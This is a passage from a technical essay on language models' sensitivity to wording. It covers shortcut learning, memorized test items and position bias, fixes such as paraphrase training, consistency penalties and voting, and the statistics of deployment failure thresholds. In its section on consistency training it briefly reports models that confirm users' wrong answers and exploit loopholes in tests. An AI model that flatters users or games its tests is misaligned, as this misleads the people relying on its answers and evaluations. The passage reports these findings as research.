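| Another subject's pattern | 42% | 51% | 40% |

Swapping in antonyms reversed the meaning of the sentence but hardly affected the models' answers, while using another subject's pattern roughly halved their accuracy. Shaib and colleagues controlled the training data, so this is good causal evidence that a model can learn the shortcut. The random-word result limits how far the Paris example can be generalized, because these models usually failed once the sentence stopped making sense.

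The evidence that existing models rely on such shortcuts is much weaker. GPT-4o's accuracy on a sentiment task with synonyms fell from 69% on "in-domain" patterns to 36% on "cross-domain" ones. But the test defines a pattern as in-domain if the model answered correctly with it, and as cross-domain if the model failed. A model will naturally do worse on slight rewordings of prompts it has already failed, whatever caused the failures. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o and Llama-4 results speculative because they don't know whether those models trained on the relevant data.

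This explanation predicts that changes in sentence structure will lower scores more than synonyms do. But in tests by Kostić and colleagues, synonyms lowered scores more on MMLU, partly because some were faulty, and about as much on a reading test. Sentence patterns therefore probably aren't the main reason for the average drops in score on those tests.

Wording and layout could matter more to a company that fine-tunes a model on its own records. If its past cancellations were nearly all commands ("Please cancel my subscription") and its billing complaints were nearly all questions, the model might treat "Can I end my plan today?" as a complaint. It might also close the account of someone who writes "Please pause my subscription". The company could test for this by writing cancellations as questions and billing complaints as commands.

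Formal language may act as a similar clue. *PSF-Med* (2026) examines 158 cases in which rewording a question about a chest X-ray changed a medical model's answer. One internal feature, which is active for formal clinical language and inactive for casual phrasing, often changed sharply between the two wordings. This is a correlation, and because the set includes only cases where the answer changed, it can't show how often the feature changes while the answer stays the same.

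*Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) links complex sentences to failure on math word problems, but the same caution applies, since harder problems may simply need longer sentences. Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models, and their results may not apply to them, because a reasoning model could restate an oddly worded request before acting on it.

### Memorized test questions

A model that saw a test question during training may recall the answer from the exact wording and fail when the question is reworded. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, reports that two 7B models were less accurate on science questions when the questions were paraphrased, and takes this as a sign of memorization or brittleness. The experiment doesn't separate the two, because either would lower accuracy.

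*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) also compares each original question with a paraphrase. It assumes that a model with the real skill will do equally well on both, so any model that is merely sensitive to wording could look as if it had memorized the test. A better design would add questions that nobody has published:

| Cause | Old public questions | New unpublished questions |
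|---|---|---|
| Memorized wording | Accuracy falls after rewording | Accuracy stays the same |
| General fragility | Some answers get better and others get worse | The same happens |

The new and old questions need to be about equally hard, and both sets must still be valid after rewording. Testers should also use several paraphrases, because the original wording should stand out from them if the model memorized it, but not if the model is fragile to rewording in general. Faghih and colleagues found changes in both directions on old public questions, which fits general fragility better than memorization alone.

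The strongest causal evidence comes from deliberately putting test questions into the training data, as *Hubble* (2025) did with varying numbers of copies. On one test, accuracy rose for questions that appeared more than 16 times. On another, ordinary models scored close to zero, while models trained on some of the test scored over 50% even on questions they had never seen, probably because they had learned how the test worked. A leak can therefore raise a score without the model memorizing the question, and that part of the gain might survive rewording.

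Paraphrasing can also miss real memorization. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that leaked paraphrases can raise scores too, and that searches for matching text don't find them. A model can also store a question without using it to answer. Evidence that a question was online, such as the link between web exposure and larger losses in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, is therefore only correlational.

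If a model has memorized a well-known test, almost any rewording should lower its score, even a tidy paraphrase. Memorization should not cause a similar loss on a customer's message, which was never in a benchmark. For the subscription company, memorization mainly means that the model's published score was too high. Outside researchers can't plant questions in the training data of the leading 2026 reasoning models, because they don't control that data.

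### Preferences for a position or a letter

When a model chooses from a list, it may favor an option because of its position or label. *PageRecall* (2026), a system that answers questions from research papers, chose D for 22 of 50 questions, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly. D was also the last option, so the result doesn't show whether the system preferred the letter or the position. Shuffling the answers under fixed labels doesn't separate the two explanations, because D is still last.

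Changing the labels does. Suppose the company's agent has to choose between cancelling, pausing, refunding and transferring an account:

| Labels from first to last | If the agent prefers D | If the agent prefers the last position |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | It picks the last option | It picks the last option |
| D, C, B, A | It picks the first option | It picks the last option |

The tester should also rotate the four actions so that each appears once in every position. With two label orders, that makes eight prompts per item, and repeating each prompt shows how much of the variation is due to chance.

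*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a similar experiment on 400 legal questions, in which the models saw only the answer options. Claude Sonnet preferred the last position under every set of labels, and changing the labels changed only the strength of that preference (0.310 to 0.477). Earlier work summarized in *Bits or permutations?* (2026) identified the labels as a main cause of such preferences, so the relative influence of labels and position may depend on the model.

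These experiments show that moving an option causes the answer to change, but they don't explain why a model prefers certain positions. This preference probably matters most when the model is unsure. In *Bits or permutations?*, Tamba tested every answer order on four commercial models and could detect a position preference only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that, the models made too few mistakes for a preference to show.

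A model's preference for a position or letter predicts failures when someone reorders answer options, retrieved documents or a list of tools, but not when a customer makes a typo. It also can't fully explain the changed answers in the 20-option experiment described earlier.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models less sensitive to position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models performed more evenly wherever the relevant document appeared. But in *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), reasoning models still scored highest on GPQA-Diamond when the correct answer always came first. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small models all showed a stronger position preference, one of them in the opposite direction, when researchers asked them to explain their reasoning before making economic choices. These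 studies don't establish how the strongest 2026 reasoning models behave.

### Do internal signals of truth depend on familiar wording?

A model might know a fact but fail to use it when the question looks odd, or its internal representation of the fact might itself depend on the wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) investigates which explanation is right. The study used probes, small classifiers that try to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's internal activations. It also asked the model whether each statement was true and compared the probabilities of the two answers.

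They altered statements from four datasets with typos, stray punctuation, translation, negation and reversed word order ("Much to learn, you still have"). To estimate how unfamiliar each version was, they used perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

Here N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, Haller and colleagues confirmed that statements with high perplexity tended to contain phrases that were rare in that data.

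New probes were trained on each altered dataset, since the original probes might have failed only because they didn't suit the new text. If a new probe still fails, that suggests the signal itself has become weaker or harder to find.

The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. Random guessing would score 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUC on simple statements started at 0.96 or higher with all three methods and fell as the wording became less familiar. The same general pattern appeared across four datasets and ten open models with up to 70 billion parameters. It also appeared on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original wording, so a correct answer to the original doesn't mean the signal is robust.

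The size of the effect is hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues report "standardized" slopes as steep as −1.76, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor can't go below −1, so they must have scaled theirs differently. They also report −0.53 for what appears to be the same model, probe and dataset. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than comparisons of its size.

The researchers changed the text themselves, so their results are causal evidence that some changes weaken the signal. The evidence that unfamiliar wording is the reason is correlational, and some results don't fit that explanation. Translation into French or Spanish weakened the signal sharply without raising perplexity. The signal was also fragile on some topics with familiar wording, such as high school US history, but held up better on electrical engineering, where the original wording was less familiar.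 The researchers did not test whether a weaker signal causes wrong answers, which would require changing the signal directly and observing the model's answers.

Other probe studies seem to disagree, partly because they test different things. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a nearly perfect honesty probe fell to an AUC of 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased questions. But the researchers reused the original probe, so the signal may have moved rather than disappeared. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on original answers still reached 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. Those rewordings only added openings such as "Simply put", a much milder change than typos or reversed word order.

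If Haller and colleagues are right, heavy typos and unusual sentence structures should hurt most, and ordinary paraphrases should hurt only if they make the text less familiar. They didn't test ordinary paraphrases, because it is hard to automate producing ones that are unusual enough but keep the meaning. They also didn't test any 2026 reasoning models. Their probes read the model's state at the end of a statement, before the model had written anything, and a reasoning model might recover by first restating the claim in more familiar words.

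## Ways to reduce sensitivity to wording and layout

A developer can make a model less sensitive to wording by changing its training, while a company that only rents a model can change the software around it. Either fix should work on types of variation that its makers didn't prepare for, and the system should still respond to differences that matter, such as "pause" instead of "cancel".

### Training on varied wordings

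The simplest method is to reword the requests in the training data and keep the correct answers. The cleanest test of it comes from robotics. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, studied OpenVLA, a language model adapted to turn a camera image and an instruction into a robot's movements. Their version had learned from just ten instructions, each always in the same words. They trained it further on the same demonstrations with 210 phrasings of those instructions. A control copy got the same amount of extra training in the original words. The table shows how often each version completed its task in simulation:

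| | Original instruction | Paraphrase | New, chattier phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Extra training, original words | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| Extra training, varied words | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The control shows that the improvement came from the varied wording rather than the extra training. The benefit also extended to polite and rambling phrasings that were absent from training. Typos, also absent from training, still lowered the model's score by 6.8 points, down from 28.8.

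To check that the model hadn't started ignoring its instructions, the researchers gave it the instruction for a different task in the same scene. The two instructions differed only in how they specified which of two black bowls to pick up, yet the model completed the original task only 2.8% of the time, about as rarely as before. Few other studies include either the control or this check. But a model trained on only ten sentences benefits unusually much from training on more, so a general chat model would probably improve less.

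Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, ran a harder test in which both the tasks and the wording were new. They trained four small models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others. Training with several instruction templates per dataset instead of one raised Llama-3.2-1B's score on its worst template from 0.21 to 0.36, on a word-overlap scale from 0 to 1. The results also depended on how they grouped examples into batches, the sets of examples a model processes before each adjustment to its parameters. When a batch contained every template for the same example, the templates pulled 57% to 64% of the model's parameters in conflicting directions. Using one template per batch gave the most reliable gains.

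Even so, the gap between the best and worst templates remained 40% to 57% of the score, whatever the training method. For Llama-3.1-8B, several methods significantly lowered the worst template's score. Varied wording therefore seems a good fix only for tasks a company can name in advance.

### Penalizing inconsistent answers

Consistency training adds a penalty when a model treats two equivalent inputs differently. A simple loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

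L = −log P(y | x) − log P(y | x′) + λD(x, x′)

Here x is a request, x′ is a paraphrase of it and y is the correct answer. The first two terms are large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. D measures how much the model's answer probabilities differ between the two wordings, and λ sets the weight of that difference.

Suppose the company's agent gives "cancel" a probability of 0.9 for one wording and 0.6 for another, with the rest going to "pause". If D is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice, the penalty is about 0.27. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities match, whether both are 0.9 or both are 0.1, so the first two terms have to push the model toward the right answer.

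Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, using only the consistency penalty. The model learned to answer "Yes" to everything. With the accuracy terms restored, the number of answers that changed after rewording fell from 23 to 7 out of 158, while the number of correct answers fell by only three. On a second collection of X-rays, the share of answers that changed fell from 13.6% to 7.8%.

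Radiology also has wording differences that a model must not ignore. "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?" need opposite answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan found an internal feature that was active for the first kind of question and inactive for the second, and adjusting it reversed one of the model's flips. Training a model to respond less to such a feature could make it confuse the two questions, so a fair test should include pairs like this one.

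The penalty probably doesn't add much to varied training data. *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (2024) reports that training with the penalty beat plain training on reworded examples while using a tenth as many of them. The tasks included working out what a user wants, which is close to our company's problem. But when Sadrieh and Štefánik tried the same method on new tasks, varied templates alone usually did as well or better. On both Llama models, the penalty made answers more alike for the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on the new ones. They tuned the size of the penalty on only the two smallest models, so better settings might help.

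A single measure of similarity between two long answers can miss one changed fact. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for summaries using LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. The method splits each summary into segments, matches them with segments from the summary of an altered article, and puts the largest penalty on the segments that differ most in meaning from their matches. It also discourages large changes to the added weights.

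The results for this method are mixed. On news articles, typos, synonyms and paraphrasing lowered the summaries' word-overlap score by an average of 0.12%, compared with 0.64% for SMART and 8.1% for R3F, two earlier methods. However, the 0.12% average seems to count gains on some changes against losses on others, and would otherwise be about 0.26%. The meaning of the summaries also changed slightly more than with SMART. On biomedical articles, typos lowered one model's score by 32%, compared with 5% with SMART.

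The method did better when Li, Wang and colleagues trained a model on news and tested it on biomedical articles. Paraphrasing lowered its score by 6.6%, compared with 13.9% for SMART. This tested the method on a new subject, but not on a new kind of variation. The typo test also deleted words at random, so a model could score well by writing the same summary even when deleting a "not" had changed the article's meaning.

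Consistency training can also work without labeled answers. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) take the majority answer across several prompt formats and train the model to give that answer for every format. Across 11 datasets, agreement between formats rose by 11.6% on average. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations. The method also helped with formats not used in training.

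But if the agent reads "pause" as "cancel" in most wordings, this method trains away the few correct answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training on models deliberately given faults. One fault was confirming users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems, and all seven methods made it worse more often than better. They usually reduced other faults, such as exploiting loopholes in a test. Much of that reduction seemed to come from retraining the models on their own outputs rather than from making those outputs agree.

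### Training on difficult wordings

Ordinary paraphrases may be too easy to teach a model much. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, look for harder ones with a method called Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing. Paraphrases that led to bad answers tended to produce internal states further from those of the original request, although the link was modest (a correlation of 0.36). Their method therefore doesn't write paraphrases at all. It alters the internal state directly:

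1. Take a training request and its correct response. Record the model's loss on that response, J₀.
2. Add a set of numbers, δ, to the model's internal state at one layer. This stands in for a paraphrase.
3. Make δ as large as possible while keeping the new loss, J_δ, within a small margin ε of J₀. This limit is meant to preserve the request's meaning.
4. If the loss moves outside the margin, increase the penalty for doing so and adjust δ again. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
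5. Freeze δ and update the model so that it gives the correct response with δ in place.
6. Mix these updates with ordinary fine-tuning, and repeat for other requests.

Steps 2 to 4 form the inner loop, which solves

maximize ‖δ‖ subject to |J_δ − J₀| ≤ ε

Step 5 is the outer loop. The limit on the loss keeps δ from turning the request into nonsense, but it also excludes any change that the model handles much worse. The search therefore finds wordings that are distant from the original rather than ones that hurt the model's performance, and a person might not be able to write them.

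Fu and Barez tested the method on the requests from Cao and colleagues' worst-prompt study. The table gives the worst-case win rate against GPT-4, which counts only the lowest-scoring wording of each request:

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Fine-tuning with added paraphrases | 1.77% | 1.64% | 2.50% |
| Consistency penalty | 3.09% | 1.00% | 1.36% |
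| Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing | 1.99% | 1.59% | 4.01% |

These are the paper's headline gains of 0.5 to 4 points. The largest comes from only 40 requests, and a simpler method did better on each of the other two models. In a second set of results, the new method scores 4.98% on what appears to be the same Llama-3-8B test, so differences between training runs may be as large as the gains. Training used no paraphrases, so all the test wordings were new to the model. Scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed, but those tests don't measure whether the model still distinguishes "pause" from "cancel".

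Yu, Wu and colleagues look for difficult wordings in actual text. For *Hallucination-R1*, they trained a small model to write varied paraphrases, rewarding it only if a judge model found the meaning unchanged. They then added a reward for paraphrases that made another model answer wrongly. Finally, they used the resulting paraphrases to fine-tune Qwen3-8B on short factual questions.

The share of questions that Qwen3-8B got right in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, but the share it got right in at least one wording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. The model became more consistent without learning more facts, and it lost a few answers that it had reached only in a favorable wording. The improvement held when other models wrote the test paraphrases (5.7% to 18.3% with DeepSeek-V3's) and was smaller on a dataset not used in training (3.8% to 8.1%). The only baseline was the untuned model, so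 without a control like the one in the robot study, it is unclear how much of the gain came from practice on short factual questions rather than from the difficult wordings.

### Restating the request

A model can also restate a request before answering it. In *RoParQ*, Choi fine-tuned three small models to restate a multiple-choice question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option was still right. All three became more accurate and more consistent on general knowledge questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average standard deviation in accuracy between wordings fell from about 0.22 to 0.16.

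Results on math were less encouraging. Llama's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5% as it became more consistent, while Mistral-7B became more accurate but less consistent. The prompt also told only the tuned models to restate the question, so some of the gain may come from that instruction rather than the tuning, although step-by-step reasoning alone barely protected Claude in Brittlebench. The test paraphrases came from the same two models as the training paraphrases, and Choi did not test questions where small differences in wording matter.

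A company can get a similar effect without training by having a model rewrite each message before its agent reads it. This adds one model call per message. The rewriter typically fails by dropping a detail. A customer might write "cancel my sub pls, just the 2nd one tho, its on my work email", and the rewriter might return "Please cancel the subscription under my work email." The agent then cancels both subscriptions, because nothing in its input suggests a mistake. If the agent also receives the original message, it may notice the missing detail.

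Small models seem to be bad at rewriting requests. When Fu and Barez had their fine-tuned models rewrite each request before answering, Llama-3-8B's average win rate fell from 15.4% to 6.7%, and Mistral-7B's fell from 12.6% to 7.4%. Li, Tan and colleagues considered a stricter kind of rewriting, which replaces the user's words with the nearest instruction from training. This method selected the wrong instruction for a quarter of the paraphrases with a new sentence structure, even though there were only ten options.

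If typos are the main problem, the rewriter should correct them and leave everything else alone, but language models tend to polish the text as well. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes how to limit this by generating several corrections and keeping only the edits that recur. Necessary corrections tend to be the same each time, while stylistic changes vary. The method takes several model calls and would still let through a mistake the model makes every time, such as "correcting" an unusual product name.

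The company may not need a model to reformat pasted forms. A short program can convert "Request: cancel subscription" into the layout the agent handles best. It costs almost nothing to run, but it may stop working if the form changes.

### Asking the customer and fixing the output format

If a message lacks a necessary fact, rewording it won't help, and the agent has to ask for the fact. RealSWE suggests that such gaps do more harm than casual style. Asking requires another model call and takes some of the customer's time, and some customers will leave before answering. The typical failure is asking for information the agent already has.

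The same model decides whether to ask, so that decision can depend on wording too. The agent might act on a formal message but ask a needless question when someone writes the same thing casually. The company can test for this by rewording messages that include the account details and messages that omit them in several ways, then counting unnecessary questions and wrong guesses.

A fixed output schema restricts the agent's reply to certain fields and values, such as "action: cancel" or "action: pause". It needs no extra model calls, and it should work for every wording of the message because it acts on the output. But it only prevents replies that the billing software can't parse. If the agent misunderstands the message, it will still produce a valid command for the wrong action.

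It can also hide uncertainty, as the "solved" label did in the study of impossible mechanics problems. The list of actions should therefore include "ask the customer" and "pass to a person", so that the agent can signal when it is unsure.

### Voting and passing cases to a person

The company could also have the agent answer three wordings of each request and take the majority decision. This takes four calls instead of one, with one call to write two paraphrases and three to answer. The software has to wait for the vote before taking any action, or the agent might issue the same refund three times.

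Suppose each answer is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are right is

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

Voting would then cut the failure rate from 10% to 2.8%. In practice, a model that fails on one wording of a request often fails on others. The table compares independent errors with two other cases. In one, the three answers are right or wrong together on half of requests and independent on the rest. In the other, they are always right or wrong together. All three cases assume only one possible wrong action.

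| | Independent | Together on half of requests | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 97.2% | 93.6% | 90% |
| The answers disagree | 27% | 13.5% | 0% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 5% | 10% |

In the middle case, shared errors remove half of the gain. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent answers N correlated ones are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

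where ρ is the correlation between errors. In the middle case ρ is 0.5, so three answers are worth 1.5, and no number of extra answers would be worth more than 2. The study tried to lower the correlation in competition math by telling each voter to use a different strategy, such as working backwards, and this didn't help.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Each weaker model's vote also counted as much as the best model's, which would lower the result even without shared errors.

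Voting did little for the robot in Li, Tan and colleagues' study. With one paraphrase, it completed 47.6% of tasks. Choosing the most central of the actions suggested by three paraphrases raised this only to 53.2%, a difference that could be chance, compared with 85.6% for the original instruction. They explain the problem with a formula for the average of K answers:

expected squared error = (average bias)² + (average variance) / K

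Adding paraphrases reduces random error (variance) but not the error that a wording causes every time (bias), unless the paraphrases' biases happen to cancel. The four queries in a related test also required about three times the resources of one, even when the computer processed them together.

That robot had learned only one wording of each instruction, so nearly every paraphrase was a bad prompt. Voting seems to work better for models with broader training. In *Mind Your Format* (2024), combining answers from five prompt layouts raised accuracy and made it less dependent on the layout, although smaller groups of layouts could do worse if they included a bad one. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that averaging models' scores over paraphrases made their grading of robots' work steadier and more accurate.

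However, more agreement doesn't always mean more accuracy. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that voting over ten equivalent prompts raised agreement from 0.71 to 0.95 when GPT-4o mini labelled text, but cautions that the labels were not necessarily more correct.

The company can use the grid of results it already has to predict how much voting would help. System A in the earlier example failed the same 10 items in every wording, so voting would not fix any of them. System B never failed an item in more than one wording, so a vote over any three wordings would fix every failure. The grid should include "pause" messages, because if every paraphrase changes "pause" to "cancel", the vote will be unanimous but wrong.

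Instead of taking the majority answer, the company can act only when all three answers agree and pass the rest to a person. This needs the same four calls, plus staff. With independent errors, employees would handle 27% of requests, and only 0.1% would be unanimous mistakes, which no one would notice. In the middle case, employees would handle half as many requests, but 5% of all requests would be unanimous mistakes. A light workload could therefore mean that the agent is reliable or that its errors are shared. To find out which, someone has to check a random sample of the cases where all three answers agreed.

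## Setting a robustness threshold for deployment

Once the subscription company has made its agent as robust as it can, it has to decide whether the agent is good enough to release. A single pass mark for every use, such as 99%, would be too strict for some systems and far too loose for others. If 1% of a writing assistant's suggestions are poor, users can delete them, but a refund agent with the same error rate that handles 50,000 requests a month makes 500 mistakes with other people's money.

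The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, give the example of a filter that selects videos for children. The filter can reject some harmless videos but must not show a harmful one, so a parent would learn very little from an error rate that combines the two. They argue that the tolerance for error has to depend on where people use the system and be lower in areas such as clinical decisions.

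### From tolerable harm to a failure rate

A company can work backwards from the harm it is willing to accept:

failure rate ≤ tolerated failures / (requests × share not caught)

The tolerated failures are the mistakes that reach customers in a given period, and the share not caught is the fraction of the agent's mistakes that get past every later check. Suppose the agent receives 50,000 refund requests a month, the company will tolerate five uncaught errors, and its checks catch 80% of errors. (These numbers are invented.) The limit is then

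5 / (50,000 × 0.2) = 0.0005, or 0.05%

At this rate the agent would make 25 errors a month. The checks would catch 20, and five would reach customers.

Choosing five is a judgment about harm, and the company should make it before seeing any test results. The choice depends on how much harm an error does, who suffers it, and whether the harm can be reversed. The company can't assume that the customer will bear the loss. Rabanser and colleagues describe an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages.

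The share caught is often the least certain number in the formula. To measure it, the company can plant errors and count how many its staff and software find. If they find 40 out of 50, the estimate is 80%, but the true share could easily be 70%, which would lower the limit to 0.033%. The agent's own confidence may not help much. On GAIA, the test that involves browsing the web, Rabanser and colleagues found that newer agents were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse.

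The formula also gives an average, so an agent exactly at the limit would, by chance, let through more than five errors in about 38% of months. To stay at or below five in 95% of months, the company would need a limit of about 0.026%, roughly half as high.

### How much testing the limit requires

Suppose the company runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

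n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because at any higher rate the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. To show that the rate is below 0.05%, the company needs about 3/0.0005 = 6,000 trials without a failure.

A good agent could easily fail this test. If its true failure rate were 0.025%, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 6,000 trials without an error. The company can allow a few failures if it runs more trials:

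| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.05% | Chance that an agent at half the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 31% |
| 2 | 12,600 | 39% |
| 12 | 38,900 | 82% |

It has to choose a row in advance. Otherwise it could keep adding trials after each failure until the result looked good enough.

The calculation assumes independent trials, but variants of one item tend to succeed or fail together. The approximation for correlated votes works here too. With m variants per item and a correlation of ρ, the company multiplies the number of trials by

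1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five variants and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the company needs about 18,000 trials instead of 6,000, or 3,600 items with five variants each. If running the agent costs more than writing new items, the company would do better to use 6,000 items with one randomly drawn variant each.

For a test with no failures, the approximation overestimates the number of trials needed. For example, if all five variants succeed or fail together on half of the items and independently on the rest, the correlation is also 0.5, but about 10,000 trials would be enough. The company can't estimate the correlation between failures from a test that has none, so it has to take the figure from earlier tests or assume a high one.

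The test set from earlier sections, with 200 items and ten variants of each, is much too small. At the same correlation, its 2,000 messages are equivalent to about 364 independent trials. Even a perfect score would only show that the failure rate is below roughly 0.8%, which is 16 times the limit.

These calculations also assume that the test messages match the input mix. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The company needs to know the second, and running more trials can't make up for a type of message that the test leaves out. If the test contains no transcribed phone calls, but they make up 1% of requests and fail 5% of the time, they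 alone will produce an overall failure rate of 0.05%.

Grading has to be very accurate too. If 1% of the variants are faulty, 6,000 trials could produce 60 false failures, so someone should read every apparent failure. But this check would not catch real failures that the grader missed. If the grader misses a fifth of them, the company needs 7,500 clean trials to support the same claim.

### Groups and long tasks

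Suppose another service has a limit of 1.5%. For 5% of its users, perhaps people writing in a second language, 10% of requests fail. For everyone else, 1% fail. The average is

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.45%

The service meets its limit, although one group is ten times as likely to get a wrong result.

A company can set a minimum success rate for each group of users as well as an overall one. If the minimum is 98%, the company has to show that each group's failure rate is no higher than 2%. This takes 150 trials per group with no failures, or about 970 if the company allows up to 12 failures so that a group with a 1% failure rate will usually pass. A random sample of 6,000 messages would include only about 300 from a group that makes up 5% of users, so the company would have to collect extra messages from smaller groups and weight the results when it calculates the overall success rate.

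Failures also build up over long tasks. If an agent takes 20 steps and each one independently succeeds 99% of the time, the task succeeds only 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. To keep the task's failure rate at 0.05%, each step could fail only 0.0025% of the time, and showing that a single step meets this limit would take about 120,000 trials without a failure.

Steps are rarely independent, so the company should test whole tasks. An agent that notices and corrects half its errors would succeed about 90% of the time in this example. If the agent misreads the customer's message at the start, all the later steps may be wrong for the same reason, and multiplying the step rates would count one failure many times.

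Shorter tasks can also reduce the risk. Rabanser and colleagues recount that Microsoft limited the length of Bing chatbot conversations in 2023 after the chatbot behaved erratically in long ones. Our subscription company could similarly have its agent hand a case to a person after a set number of steps.

### What to put a limit on

The 0.05% limit covers every failure, whatever its cause. A company could also limit the performance lost to rewording, set a minimum worst-case accuracy, or cap the number of severe flips, where one wording leads to the right action and another causes serious harm.

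| Limit | Example rule | An agent that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Total failure | At most 0.05% of requests fail | One whose few failures are all serious |
| Loss from rewording | Rewording adds at most 0.02 percentage points to the failure rate | One that fails 10% of requests however people word them |
| Worst-case accuracy | At least 99% of items succeed in all ten wordings | One that fails the other 1% every time |
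| Severe flips | No rewording sends money to the wrong account | One that makes many minor errors |

The main limit should usually be on the total failure rate, because a customer who gets the wrong refund doesn't care whether the wording caused it. A limit on the performance lost to rewording can even favor the worse agent. If one agent fails on 0.01% of clean messages and 0.04% of reworded ones, while another fails on 0.2% of both, the rule in the table would reject the first and accept the second. Measuring the loss from rewording is more useful for deciding what to fix.

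Worst-case accuracy is stricter and suits services that must treat equivalent requests alike, such as those that process benefit claims. The rule must specify how many wordings to test, because worst-case accuracy falls as more wordings are tested.

Severe failures need their own limit because an average can hide them. Rabanser and colleagues score agents by multiplying the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. A minor violation counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1, so an agent that commits one serious violation in 100 tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits four minor ones. The researchers leave this score out of their overall reliability figure because good results elsewhere could hide rare disasters. In their airline tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for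 every model.

Testing alone can't show that severe failures are rare enough. If the company sees no severe failures in 18,000 trials that are statistically equivalent to 6,000 independent ones, the true rate could still be close to 0.05%, or 25 severe failures a month. The company would do better to limit the harm from such failures by capping the amount the agent can refund, allowing payments only to the original card, and delaying large refunds so that someone has time to cancel them.

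### Matching human experts

Another possible standard is that the agent should do at least as well as the people who currently do the job. This is easy to explain and addresses whether customers would be worse off after the change. It also avoids holding an agent to a standard that no clerk has met.

Suppose the company's clerks get 0.2% of refunds wrong. If the same checks catch 80% of their errors, 20 wrong refunds reach customers each month. An agent with a 0.1% failure rate would fail the 0.05% test, but rejecting it would leave customers with twice as many wrong refunds as deploying it.

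There are still good reasons to hold the agent to a higher standard than the clerks. A clerk who misunderstands a phrase affects only that clerk's customers, and a colleague may notice. Every copy of the agent shares the same weakness, so a customer who tries again may get the same wrong answer. The agent could also match the clerks' average while making fewer small errors and more large ones.

The comparison has to give both sides the same account records and the same messages, with all their typos and missing punctuation. In the medical study described earlier, GPT-4o would have looked as good as the physicians if the study had used only tidy cases.

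Comparing the agent with people also requires a precise estimate of how well people do. If an audit finds 20 errors in 10,000 past refunds, the clerks' true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12% to 0.31%. The company also has to decide whether to compare the agent with an average clerk, an experienced one, or one whose work a supervisor checks. I would treat human performance as a minimum for replacing people and keep a separate limit on severe harm.

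### Stricter limits for more autonomous systems

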